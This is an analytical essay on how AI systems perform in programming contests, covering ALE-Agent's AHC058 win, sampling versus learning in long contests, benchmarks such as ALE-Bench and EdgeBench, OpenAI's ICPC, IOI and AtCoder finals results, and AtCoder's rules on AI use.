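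In four hours, the agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an average of one every three seconds. If each response took three and a half minutes, the average for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier ALE-Bench tests, about 70 calls would have been running at any moment. The newer models may have taken longer, in which case the number would have been higher. The total cost was about $1,300. API fees made up about $1,000 of that, or 21 cents per call, and the rest went to servers and other infrastructure.

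The 4,773 calls include some that the agent made to analyse results, so the figure is not a count of programs. Sakana AI had added a step, absent from the original ALE-Agent, that passes written lessons from one batch of programs to later requests. Sakana AI now thinks this "self-learning mechanism" played an important role in the win, along with the number of calls and the expert knowledge in the prompts. It says it has not yet established which parts of the design contributed most.

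The agent made more than five times as many calls per problem as the version in the ALE-Bench ablation, but it also had newer models and written lessons from earlier attempts, so we can't tell from the win how much volume alone helped. Many attempts were not enough for a weaker model. The best of the 25,600 independent programs that Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew from gpt-oss-120b scored 7% less than Nochide's simulated annealing earned without an overall plan.

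### How the idea emerged

Sakana AI found in the logs that the agent had compared the growth of the machines to compound interest. Early on, the agent worked out fast ways to calculate production. It also noted that different initial strategies led to very different results, which is close to the weakness of annealing that Nochide describes in the slides. When the first choice of machine matters this much, it makes sense to look for moves that can change it later.

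Sakana AI's announcement does not describe the steps from that note to the rebuilding moves, or give the number of unsuccessful attempts. Nochide, who also read the logs, says that the agent tried a vast number of variations in promising directions. This suggests that the search was partly guided and that most calls went to versions of ideas that already looked good. Many of those calls were probably still wasted, as in the evolutionary runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined.

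### How two experts read the result

Before the contest, Nochide expected language models to find the problem difficult because a good greedy method seemed to require learning from experiments, which Sakana AI had reported as a weakness of ALE-Agent after AHC047. Nochide was "stunned" by the result and attributes it to an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning, an advantage that people do not have. But the experimental insight Nochide had expected a winner to need did not appear in the logs, and Nochide judged that people had still done better on the greedy part.

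Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AHCs at AtCoder and won the 2010 TopCoder Open, gives more credit to the method. Iwata says that in earlier contests ALE-Agent usually chose a solution within the range the setters expected and placed high by implementing and tuning it very well, especially in short contests, but that this time it went beyond what they expected. Iwata thinks the varied greedy methods in the rebuilding moves gave the agent its edge.

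Nochide calls the agent's greedy work weaker than people's, while Iwata credits it for the win. They can both be right, because a poor greedy choice matters most when a program uses the method only once, to choose its plan. Inside simulated annealing, the program uses the method repeatedly to propose new plans, so many of them can be bad as long as the method is fast and some of the plans are good. The winning program was doing a kind of best-of-many search within its two seconds.

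Nochide's scores support this explanation. A carefully designed greedy method followed by ordinary annealing scored 843,057,477. The agent's program scored 0.6% higher, so if its greedy method was weaker, the rebuilding moves and faster code must have more than made up for it.

By Iwata's account, the agent found an approach that the setters had not planned for and carried it out slightly better than anyone else. Sakana AI claims more than this, describing the program as a "novel algorithm" and the win as proof that AI is capable of original scientific discovery. But changing a large part of a solution at once is an established technique in optimisation, and yosupo, working alone, used it in the same four hours and finished 0.08% behind.

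A lead of 0.08% could also depend on the choice of inputs. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), which trains a small model on AHC058 among other tasks, reports total scores over 150 inputs. Suppose the contest used the same number, and the difference between the top two programs varied from input to input with a standard deviation of 1%. The average difference would then have a standard error of 0.08%, as large as the lead. Even if the agent's true advantage was 0.08%, a fresh set of inputs would put yosupo first about one time in six. If the difference varied less between inputs, such a reversal would be less likely.

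### A rating of 2592

After winning AHC058, ALE-Agent had a virtual rating of 2592, one colour band below the top and equivalent to 66th place among AtCoder's active users. The win did not put it higher because ratings combine many results, and the agent's varied widely. In a simplified field where every contestant has a strength of 1000, finishing 154th out of 1,000 gives a performance of about 1380, 21st gives 1860, and first out of 805 gives 2650.

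Some of that rise reflects better models and a better agent, since AHC046 and AHC058 were more than half a year apart. The rating may therefore understate how good the agent had become by December. It may also overstate the agent's typical result, because AtCoder's ratings favour contestants with uneven results. Sakana AI says that AI does not always match top humans, and gives greater consistency as a goal.

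### Short contests in 2026

By early 2026, the setters were checking how language models handled a problem before using it. In the slides *日本橋ハーフマラソン 2026冬 (AtCoder Heuristic Contest 060)*, tomerun (2026) gives the reasons for choosing February's AHC060 problem. One was that language models struggled badly when simply given the problem. Another was that clever use of simple search methods could earn a good score without simulated annealing or beam search.

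If setters keep choosing problems in this way, AI will look weaker in later short contests than it would on the older kind of problem. The test is also a poor guide to how a system such as ALE-Agent would perform, because the test gives a model the problem statement, while ALE-Agent makes thousands of calls and tests the results. AtCoder arranged a public match against an OpenAI agent in 2026, but that was at its two-day World Tour Finals.

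Ordinary chatbots soon made the ban on automated improvement hard to apply. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reports that some would write a program, test it and improve it repeatedly in response to a standard prompt. Users could not easily tell what a service was doing internally, so a contestant might break the rules without knowing it.

AtCoder then banned generative AI in short contests in August. In its survey that summer, it said that expensive AI plans already left contestants relatively little room for their own ideas on conventional short problems. This is the organisers' judgement, and they published no comparison of results with and without AI, though they do see the entries and set the problems. Over 14 months, their concern had shifted from specialised scaffolds to services that anyone can buy.

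AtCoder also proposes to ban ALE-Agent and similar tools from the division of its long contests that allows AI, because it wants to test contestants, not their AI systems. Once AI is cheap enough, AtCoder may offer an official AI service with a fixed credit limit and allow no other AI during contests. Contestants could then use AI in short contests again, but nobody could buy more attempts than anyone else.

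## Why longer contests have favoured people, and the 2026 reversal

In 2025, AI systems did much better on problems from four-hour contests than on problems from longer ones. In the ALE-Bench tests by Imajuku and colleagues, the full version of ALE-Agent had an average performance of 2285 on short-contest problems and 1474 on long-contest ones. People average about the same in both formats (1252 and 1257), so the scoring scale does not cause the difference. Sakana AI also reported that the agent struggled with two-week contests.

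Each average comes from only five problems, with one run per problem. Results ranged from 1965 to 2880 on the short problems and from 1189 to 1740 on the long ones, so the agent scored higher on every short problem than on any long one. If the format made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 252 times. The gap is therefore probably real, but with so few problems its true size could be several hundred points larger or smaller.

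The other ALE-Bench results suggest that the gap opens as a system writes more programs.

| System | Problems | Short | Long | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, average of 22 models | 40 | 664 | 672 | −8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, four hours of revision | 40 | 1389 | 1301 | 88 |
| o4-mini-high, four hours of revision | 40 | 1677 | 1307 | 370 |
| ALE-Agent, one chain of revisions | 10 | 1121 | 1213 | −92 |
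| With expert hints and three tries at each idea | 10 | 1448 | 1079 | 369 |
| With 30 children per parent as well | 10 | 2285 | 1474 | 811 |

When each model wrote only one program, the models did equally well in short and long contests. The last step in the ALE-Agent test, which greatly increased the number of model responses, added 837 points on short problems and 395 on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from revision on long problems than on short ones, but two of its short-contest results were close to zero, and its programs sometimes ran over the time limit.

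This fits the claim that testing more candidate programs helps most in short contests, but differences between opponents could also explain part of the pattern. A program with a performance of 670 competes with beginners, who may spend only an evening on a two-week contest, while one near 2000 competes with experts, who may use most of the two weeks. As a program improves, long contests therefore become harder relative to short ones, even if extra candidates improve the program equally in both.

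### Four hours against two weeks

ALE-Bench's rules allow an AI system the full length of the original contest, but Imajuku and colleagues limited every run to at most four hours. On the five long problems in the ALE-Agent test, people had between 199 and 343 hours, averaging 235. Few contestants work all of that time, but someone who works three hours an evening for ten days still spends 30 hours on the contest.

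The gap therefore shows that four hours of search produced weaker programs, relative to people's, on long-contest problems than on short-contest ones. It can't show that AI gains less than people from extra days, because the AI systems never had them. The gap could also come from people's extra time, from the problems, which AtCoder chooses differently for long contests, or from both.

Running the agent for the whole contest would help separate the two. Ranking its program against people's scores four hours into a long contest would also help, but ALE-Bench leaves out the live standings because AtCoder treats them as confidential.

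AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem in tests of software and hacking skills. Across 289 tasks, those that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, and the test understates what a model could do on them. An AHC has the same bias, though it should be milder because an unfinished search still earns a score.

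People also had information that the AI systems lacked. The main ALE-Bench runs used only text, while contestants could see a picture or animation of their program's output. Contestants could also see their rivals' scores, and Imajuku and colleagues note that some may use these to infer how others are solving the problem. People can use both aids in short contests too, but they have more time to do so in long ones.

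### Curves that cross

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures AI abilities, describes comparisons of this kind with two curves. One curve, s_A(x), gives an agent's score after it has spent x in time or money, and the other, s_H(x), gives a person's. METR thinks that on most tasks today the agent's curve flattens sooner, so agents win with small budgets and people win with large ones. The point at which people take over is

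sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

which is the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats the person. METR calls this the *expenditure horizon*.

An early example is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR released in 2024 and gave to both agents and human experts. Agents scored higher than the experts with two hours per task, but lower with longer budgets. METR used a best-of-k method, dividing a long budget into separate attempts and counting the best one. Agents couldn't use what they learned in one attempt in the next, so extra time could help only by giving them more attempts. The models of 2024 were also far weaker than today's, so RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest.

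A small improvement in the agent can greatly increase the time a person needs to catch up. Suppose an agent scores 50 after one hour and gains 10 points each time the time limit grows tenfold, while a person scores 30 after one hour and gains 25 points for the same increase. The person catches up after about 22 hours. If a better model raises the agent's score by 10 points at every time limit, the person needs 100 hours, even though the agent gains no more from extra time than before.

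METR also points out that people and agents may work differently depending on how long they expect to have. Someone with two weeks may spend the first day on experiments that do not raise the score. A contestant's score four hours into a long contest may therefore understate what that person could score in a four-hour contest. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

### Two weeks on one problem

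In *Humans don't just sample*, Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents more time, running them for 24 hours on AHC014, a two-week contest from 2022. They compared the agents' progress with that of the people who had finished in the top 10 and top 50. In the contest problem, a program starts with marked dots on a grid. It repeatedly picks three dots and an empty point that together form a rectangle, and marks that point. Dots far from the centre are worth more.

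The agents were Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Each had five runs of up to 100 million tokens per run, in which it could submit programs, see their scores and revise them. If an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed the same session. The agents improved quickly for a few hours, but their scores had levelled off by the end of the day. The top contestants started more slowly, kept improving for days and eventually passed the agents by a wide margin.

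The researchers also worked out how fast a system would improve if it only sampled repeatedly. Suppose two entrants draw programs from the same distribution, one k_a times and the other k_b times. The best of all these programs is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first entrant wins with probability

k_a / (k_a + k_b)

If two entrants draw programs from the same distribution and each keeps its best, one with twice as many attempts as the other wins two times in three, and one with ten times as many wins 10 times in 11. Every tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds about the same number of points on an Elo-type scale, which makes a straight line when attempts are plotted logarithmically. The researchers could use this line to test whether an agent's way of working was better than simply drawing more programs. By the end of the 24 hours, the agents were gaining more slowly than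 the line. Over longer periods, the people gained faster.

This reference line gives a rough idea of how much ALE-Bench's four-hour limit might matter. On AtCoder's scale, where a 400-point difference means odds of six to one, a tenfold increase in attempts adds about 510 points. An average of 235 hours is 59 times as long as four, which would add about 910 points if the agent's rate of improvement followed the line throughout, more than the 811-point gap between ALE-Agent's short and long results. The agents in AHC014 fell below the line within a day, so ALE-Agent would probably have gained much less, but the missing time could still account for a substantial part of the gap.

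The study has some weaknesses as a comparison with people. It covers one problem, which may be unusually hard for AI. In the ALE-Bench tests, o4-mini-high had a performance of 1053 on AHC014, its third lowest on the 17 long problems. The researchers chose the human groups by final place. Contestants who stopped improving after a day were unlikely to finish in the top 10, so this selection partly explains why the chosen groups' curves rise late. Each agent also worked in one continuous session, without the broad parallel search that ALE-Agent uses.

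### Whether agents learn during a run

One proposed explanation for people's advantage in long contests is that they learn from experiments, while a fixed model only draws more programs from the same distribution. A small improvement in a person's ideas can outweigh a great many extra programs from the model, as in the earlier example with normally distributed scores.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance, tested whether an agent benefits from its own experience. Their paper, *EdgeBench*, introduces 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours. The tasks include science, software and mathematical proofs, and 19 are optimisation problems similar to those in AHCs. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task, according to the researchers' records.

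On 17 of the tasks, the researchers compared two ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to use 12 hours. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and test results. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, and only the best counted. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best of six averaged 36.1. The continuous run was also ahead at the shorter times the researchers compared, so the agent was doing more than repeated sampling.

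This is consistent with the AHC014 result, because an agent can learn enough in its first hours to beat a series of fresh starts and still be improving very little by the end of the day. The experiment also gave both approaches the same total working time. With enough machines, an entrant in a 12-hour contest could combine the two approaches by running many continuous attempts in parallel and submitting the best.

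Averaged over all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after 12. It therefore earned about three quarters of its final score in the first two hours and only 0.4 points in the last two. Zhu and colleagues found that the average score after t hours closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the average reaches half the ceiling, and β controls how steeply it rises. A curve of this type through the scores at two, four and 12 hours has a ceiling of about 54, and the agent gets halfway there in about 50 minutes. Doubling the run from 12 hours to 24 would add only about 1.5 points. On single tasks, the scores were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

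The researchers offer an explanation for this shape. Let x be the share of the attainable points that the agent has earned. If points already earned help it to find the missing ones, progress depends on how many there are of each:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again near the end because little is left to find. The theory uses the logarithm of time because the amount of searching needed grows rapidly as improvements get harder. It describes averages over many tasks, and Zhu and colleagues list conditions under which it would fail, such as a bottleneck that blocks all further progress.

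The same kind of curve fitted a smaller set of 72-hour runs. These results are good evidence that agents get diminishing returns from long runs, but people may too. Researchers would need human curves for the same tasks to find out who would win a three-day contest.

### Memory in long runs

Agents may also struggle to use a long record of earlier work. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that accumulated history eventually overwhelms agents' reasoning and makes them unstable on long tasks. The scaffold in ALE-Bench asked each model to summarise its attempts, then cleared the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to write the summary, so it could not build on its earlier work and made little progress on some problems.

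Newer agents keep notes and files outside the conversation, which should reduce this problem. Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context (the text a model can take into account at once) of either 200,000 or one million tokens. With the larger context, the agent scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. Its progress slowed with both context sizes. If a shortage of context had been the cause, the larger context's advantage should have grown during the run, but it shrank slightly.

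### Standard methods and new ideas

Another explanation is that long contests require ideas beyond standard methods. In the four-hour runs, o4-mini-high reached a performance of 2000 on six of the 40 problems, all from short contests and all suited to simulated annealing. Its best performance on a long-contest problem was 1602. Without those six problems, its short-contest average falls from 1677 to 1456, and the gap between its short-contest and long-contest averages falls from 370 to 149. Removing the best results from only the short contests exaggerates the effect, but problems suited to one well-known technique clearly produced much of the gap.

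ALE-Agent showed the same pattern when it was given expert hints, mostly about simulated annealing and beam search, and three tries at each idea. This version averaged 327 points more than the base agent on short problems but 134 fewer on long ones. Performance rose from 712 to 1320 on AHC026, a short contest, but fell from 1168 to 719 on AHC027, a long one. Advice about standard techniques is unlikely to do that much harm, so some of the fall was probably bad luck in a single run.

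Models were not limited to simulated annealing, and in a very few cases they found a suitable method of their own. DeepSeek-R1 reached 2348 on AHC035, a short contest in which contestants crossbreed seeds to combine their best qualities. The problem required a rule for choosing which seeds to keep. The model's program preferred seeds with the highest possible value in many qualities, and planted them so that neighbours complemented each other. Higher-ranked people often refined the same basic idea with techniques such as simulated annealing.

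This explanation is hard to test because AtCoder uses different types of problems in its long and short contests, so an effect of problem type could look like an effect of contest length. A fair test would give people four hours on a long-contest problem and two weeks on a short-contest one.

### Effort spent in the wrong place

ALE-Agent sometimes kept refining code that hardly affected the score, and much of the work in the evolutionary searches that Pelleriti and colleagues examined also went into small changes. This should be a greater disadvantage in a two-week contest, where strong contestants have time both to make small improvements and to replace their method.

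An agent can direct its effort better if it knows which part of its work is losing points. Zhu and colleagues followed GPT-5.5 through a 12-hour EdgeBench task, which was to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its largest gain came in the fifth hour, after separate scores for each part of the task showed that one part was lowering the total. The agent concentrated on that part and raised that part's score from 64 to 89 with 17 submissions. The agent's best total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the whole run.

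An AHC judge reports only a program's total score, so an agent has to work out why the program is losing points. People often do this by watching the program run and noticing, for instance, that a courier keeps crossing the city for one distant order. ALE-Agent's weakness at such experiments would matter more in a long contest, where people have time to run many.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much each model improved in two hours on 18 EdgeBench tasks where models had similar first scores. This gain rose about eightfold between a model from September 2025 and one from April 2026, and the researchers' fitted trend doubles roughly every three months. The newer models did not always submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions set a new best score.

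### When people run out of ideas

Extra time favours people only while they still have useful ideas to try. In AHC014, the top contestants kept improving for days. Imajuku and colleagues point out that people also often beat a contest's best score after it ends, when AtCoder reopens the problem for practice. So even two weeks was not enough to find every improvement, although some of the later gains may come from contestants learning from each other's solutions.

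People's progress must still slow on any problem that has a best possible score. If strong programs are already close to that limit, a contestant with a better idea has few points left to gain. In AHC058, the four-hour contest that ALE-Agent won against 804 people, the top two scores were 0.08% apart. Extending such a contest to two weeks might help more contestants catch up with the leaders without giving people much of an advantage over AI. A long contest favours people most on problems where one good idea leads to another and scores are still far from the best possible.

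### The ten-hour final of 2025

In July 2025, about a dozen of the world's best contestants and an OpenAI system had ten hours to solve one problem in the heuristic division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals. Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, finished first and the OpenAI system second. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives their scores as 1,812,272,558,909 and 1,654,675,725,406, a margin of about 9.5%.

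The system worked for the full ten hours without human help. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it started strongly, lost the lead, regained it and fell behind again near the end. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that it led for most of the contest.

This looks like METR's crossing curves, with the agent ahead early and a person ahead after more time. But the crossing point depends heavily on which person the agent faces, and Dębiak was the only finalist to overtake it within ten hours.

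ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* describes the problem as planning a robot's path across a 30-by-30 grid in as few moves as possible. AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata told the press that the AI was faster at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity". His comment fits the idea that people win longer contests through better methods, but it is one organiser's view of one contest and includes no detailed comparison of the two programs.

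OpenAI did not say which model it had used. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) calls it a specially adapted version, and Understanding AI describes it as an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. Without knowing how many candidate programs the model wrote or how it searched, we cannot tell how much of its second-place finish came from the number of programs it tried.

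### The two-day final of 2026

The 2026 final gave people more time. It lasted two days, and AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to any contestant who won the contest and beat OpenAI's agent. According to Understanding AI, the organisers also chose a problem designed to help people succeed.

OpenAI's agent won easily. Dębiak said it had "completely demolished human competitors" and guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was very hard to predict. The 2025 results suggested that the longer contest and the choice of problem would both favour people, so their defeat is strong evidence that two days is no longer long enough to favour them, at least against a system like OpenAI's.

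The agent could have won even if it still had diminishing returns. In the earlier example of the two curves, raising the agent's score by 10 points delayed the person's win from 22 hours to 100, although the agent gained no more from extra time than before. Models improved considerably in the year between the finals, and the eightfold rise in EdgeBench learning speed happened during that year. A better model could have won the two-day contest by finding better methods early, by continuing to improve for longer, or by searching more widely. We would need to know how its score changed over the two days to tell which of these happened.

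OpenAI does not appear to have published that record or an account of the method. The coverage of the heuristic final gives no scores either, so the margin cannot be compared with the 9.5% of 2025. The number of candidates, the amount of computing and the cost are also undisclosed. It is also not known whether the agent kept working during the ten-hour overnight break. AtCoder's rules stopped submissions during the break, but an agent with the input generator could have kept writing and testing programs.

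The best available clue to the method comes from the Algorithm division, which OpenAI's system won the next day. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on that contest's livestream that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to scale up computing during the contest (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). The heuristic agent may have used the same arrangement, but Minaiev was describing the system for exact-solution problems. Scaling up computing could mean generating many independent candidates, reasoning for longer, or running several agents that build on each other's programs.

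Dębiak's guess resembles another of METR's measures, the time a person would need to reach the score that an agent achieved with a fixed budget. If "a few more days" means three, the agent's two days equalled at least five days of work by a top contestant. In a five-day contest, the agent would have five days too, so people would not necessarily win. They could overtake it if its score had already flattened, as the agents' scores did in AHC014, but if it was still improving, they would need longer or might never catch up.

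AtCoder's ordinary long contests last several times as long as the 2026 final. The live results that Sakana AI has described in detail all come from four-hour contests, so they do not show who would win a long one. The AHC014 study suggests that in early 2026 people still had an advantage when a contest lasted two weeks, but it used publicly available agents in single sessions and stopped them after a day. Nobody has published a run in which a system as strong as OpenAI's 2026 finalist works on a long-contest problem for the full two weeks.

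## What a win by volume shows about ability

A system that writes thousands of programs may win a contest because its model is strong or because it makes so many attempts. One way to separate the two is to score the model on a single program per problem, then again with its full scaffold. Ficek and colleagues published both scores for NVIDIA's models on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals. The table converts their percentages into the average number of problems solved.

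| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One program, before contest training | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| One program, after contest training | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| With GenCorrect | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The lowest-ranked team to win gold solved nine problems, so both models needed many attempts to reach that level. Penalties for GenCorrect's rejected submissions could have made it lose a tie. Training raised Nano-CC's score by 4.1 problems, and GenCorrect raised it by another 3.3. Ultra-CC gained little from training and 2.7 problems from GenCorrect, but it could already solve more than half of the problems with one program each.

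The IOI results allow a rough comparison between training a model further and sampling more programs from it. Before contest training, Nano-CC scored 272 points on the 2025 problems with perfect selection from 200 candidates. After training, it scored 291 with a single candidate, so training helped slightly more than 200 attempts and a perfect selector did.

Even a single program can result from a lot of trial and error, because a reasoning model may try and reject several approaches before it writes the final code.

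### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the same finals, one more than the best of the 139 human teams. GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 wrote correct programs for 11 problems and the experimental model solved the last one. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025) that the first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. He also said the system had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

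OpenAI made only 20 submissions for 12 problems. But its models may have written other programs before each first submission, and OpenAI did not say how many candidates there were. In NVIDIA's tests on these problems, the best single-program result was about 70%, by the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If every problem were equally hard, a system with a 70% chance of solving each one on the first try would do so on at least 11 of the 12 only 9% of the time. OpenAI therefore probably had a considerably stronger model, chose well from several candidates, or both.

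Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved eight within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. That result would have placed it second among the university teams. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work using all the agents' attempts. Google did not give the number of agents. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

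Gemini solved ten problems, including Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to send liquid through a network of ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so a program cannot try all of the infinitely many settings. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of values, dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the answers to smaller problems, finds the best duct settings. Gemini then used the minimax theorem to turn the original problem into a search for the priority values that constrain the flow most. These values lie at the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve, so the program can find them by repeatedly comparing two points and discarding the part of the range that cannot contain the lowest point.

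Gemini found this solution within half an hour. It depends on a mathematical idea, so a scaffold could not have reached it by adjusting numbers in a wrong solution. Having several agents may still have raised the chance that one of them would think of the idea.

### A simpler scaffold at the IOI

OpenAI's IOI results point more clearly to better models. In 2024, o1-ioi needed specialised training and an elaborate selector to reach the 49th percentile. OpenAI's 2025 system finished behind only five of 330 contestants, under the same time and submission limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) describes the system as a group of general-purpose models, none trained specifically for the IOI. A light scaffold selected programs using another model and a simple rule. The strongest model in the group had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical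 Olympiad.

The system rose to the 98th percentile while its selection method became much simpler. OpenAI didn't publish how many candidates it drew, so it may also have drawn more, but o3 had already beaten o1-ioi with far fewer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, suggested that by 2026 a model alone might outperform any scaffold the team could build. NVIDIA's models still benefited from a scaffold, as GenCorrect added almost 200 points to Ultra-CC's score on the 2025 problems.

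OpenAI does not appear to have announced a result for the 2026 IOI, where NVIDIA's system outscored every contestant. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a result for the 2026 ICPC World Finals, which were due in Dubai in November, according to the University of Minnesota's *UMN Team Advances to ICPC World Finals in Dubai* (2026).

### The 2026 AtCoder Algorithm final

OpenAI's system won the Algorithm division of AtCoder's 2026 World Tour Finals, a year after the company's models were too weak to enter it. The system had seven hours, like the 12 human finalists, and no internet access. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. The system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up, tourist, scored 4,300.

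The system needed continued effort to win. It solved A, B and C about as quickly as the older contests OpenAI had tested it on, where it typically solved everything in under an hour. D and E were still unsolved after two hours and several attempts. The Decoder reports that it solved D after about three hours and E later. A, B and C alone were worth 3,300 points, less than tourist's score, so the system would have lost if it had solved neither D nor E.

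If the small harness that Borys Minaiev described ran independent attempts, the result may have depended on the amount of computing power. Suppose the system had a constant chance of solving problem D at any moment and needed three hours on average. It would solve D within seven hours 90% of the time. With a tenth of the computing power, the average wait would be 30 hours and the chance would fall to 21%. If the system instead worked through one long chain of revisions, extra machines would have helped much less.

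Minaiev also said that six months earlier the team could not have solved most of these problems, so a small harness was not enough without the newer model.

### Equal time and equal resources

The argument for calling these matches fair is that all entrants compete under the same rules. In a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that its ICPC entry had the same five hours as the students and received the problems in the same PDF. It said the ICPC's judge assessed the entry's programs "identically and concurrently" with the students'. Contests have always set a common task and deadline for entrants who differ in talent, schooling and years of practice.

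Contests do restrict equipment, however. An ICPC team has only one computer, so two members must often think on paper while the third types. Such a rule means little for an AI system that can run many copies of a model at once. NVIDIA used up to 760 GPUs at the 2026 IOI. Ficek and colleagues accept the objection and say that their result compares whole systems under the same time and submission limits, not with equal resources.

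The number of GPUs exaggerates the advantage somewhat, since a few dozen could have written the same amount of text in the available time. Money is a better common measure. ALE-Agent's win in AHC058 cost about $1,300 over four hours, which would pay for about three people at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. At the same rate, the estimated $1,700 to $38,000 for NVIDIA's IOI run would pay for two to 38 people for the contest's ten hours. These figures leave out the cost of training the models and the contestants' years of preparation. They will also date quickly if computing gets cheaper.

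Allowing an AI only one attempt puts it at a disadvantage to human contestants, who may submit 50 times. Ficek and colleagues compared ten models on the 2025 IOI, and GLM-5.2, an open model from 2026, did best with a single program per problem. It earned 396 points, or 66% of the total, which was close to the 438 required for gold.

Giving an AI system and human contestants equal time is the right way to test whether the system can solve a set of problems by a deadline. But the result is weak evidence that the model reasons better than a person on each attempt. Testing that would require comparing single attempts or results at equal cost.

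### AtCoder's rules for its own contestants

AtCoder gives humans and AI equal time in matches between them, but has increasingly kept AI out of contests between people. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) tightened a ban on generative AI in the easier Beginner and Regular Contests. It exempted the AtCoder Grand Contest, the hardest regular series, where AtCoder at first planned to set only problems that AI could not solve. AtCoder said that AI's overall effect on ratings was still small, but that many users were unhappy and enjoyed the contests less.

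That exemption lasted less than a year. In October 2025, AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the ban to the Grand Contest. AtCoder's full rules (2025) allow generative AI only for translating the problem statement. Contestants who use a chatbot for this must begin with a fixed prompt that forbids it to summarise the problem or suggest a method. They may not use AI to find bugs, complete code or convert a program to another language. They can still search the internet, use mathematical software such as Mathematica, and bring code that AI wrote before the contest.

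AtCoder's later AI ban exempts some code-completion tools in short heuristic contests because heuristic programs are much longer, and a complete ban would require too much typing. The approved tools also respond immediately. AtCoder objects to stronger AI partly because expensive plans can offer better models, more reasoning time and more trials.

AtCoder takes unequal resources seriously when people compete with each other for ratings and prizes. An exhibition match has a different purpose, and OpenAI's agent could do things in it that the other entrants could not.

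### A typical person, the best person and a pooled team

The human winner of a contest is also the best of many. If 400 equally able entrants each have an independent 30% chance of solving each of 10 problems, a typical entrant solves three. The top scorer solves 7.5 on average, purely by luck. A team of all 400, credited with every problem that any member solved, would almost certainly solve all 10.

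In real contests people differ in skill, but luck still helps the winner. If luck has half the standard deviation of skill, the top scorer among 400 people finishes about 3.3 standard deviations of skill above the average, and about 0.7 of that comes from luck. In a second contest, the same person would score about 0.7 lower on average. Beating the top human score once is therefore slightly harder than beating that person's usual score. The organisers also identify the human winner after marking everyone's work, while an AI system must choose among its own candidates before marking.

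Comparing an AI with the typical entrant shows whether it would beat most people in the contest. This is already a high standard at the ICPC, where the 139 finalist teams came from a competition involving nearly 3,000 universities. Comparing it with the best person shows whether it can win, but a single result depends on luck as well as skill for both the AI and the person. Luck on the AI's side is less of a concern for NVIDIA's result on the 2026 IOI problems, because its average score over repeated runs was above the best person's. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, described a bad first day and a comeback on the second, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

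Pooling the results of all the human contestants gives the closest human equivalent to coverage, and shows whether the AI solved any problem that all of them missed. The published results are detailed enough to do this for two contests.

| | Best human entrant | All human entrants pooled | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC 2025, problems solved | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| AtCoder Algorithm 2026, points | 4,300 | 4,300 | 8,300 |

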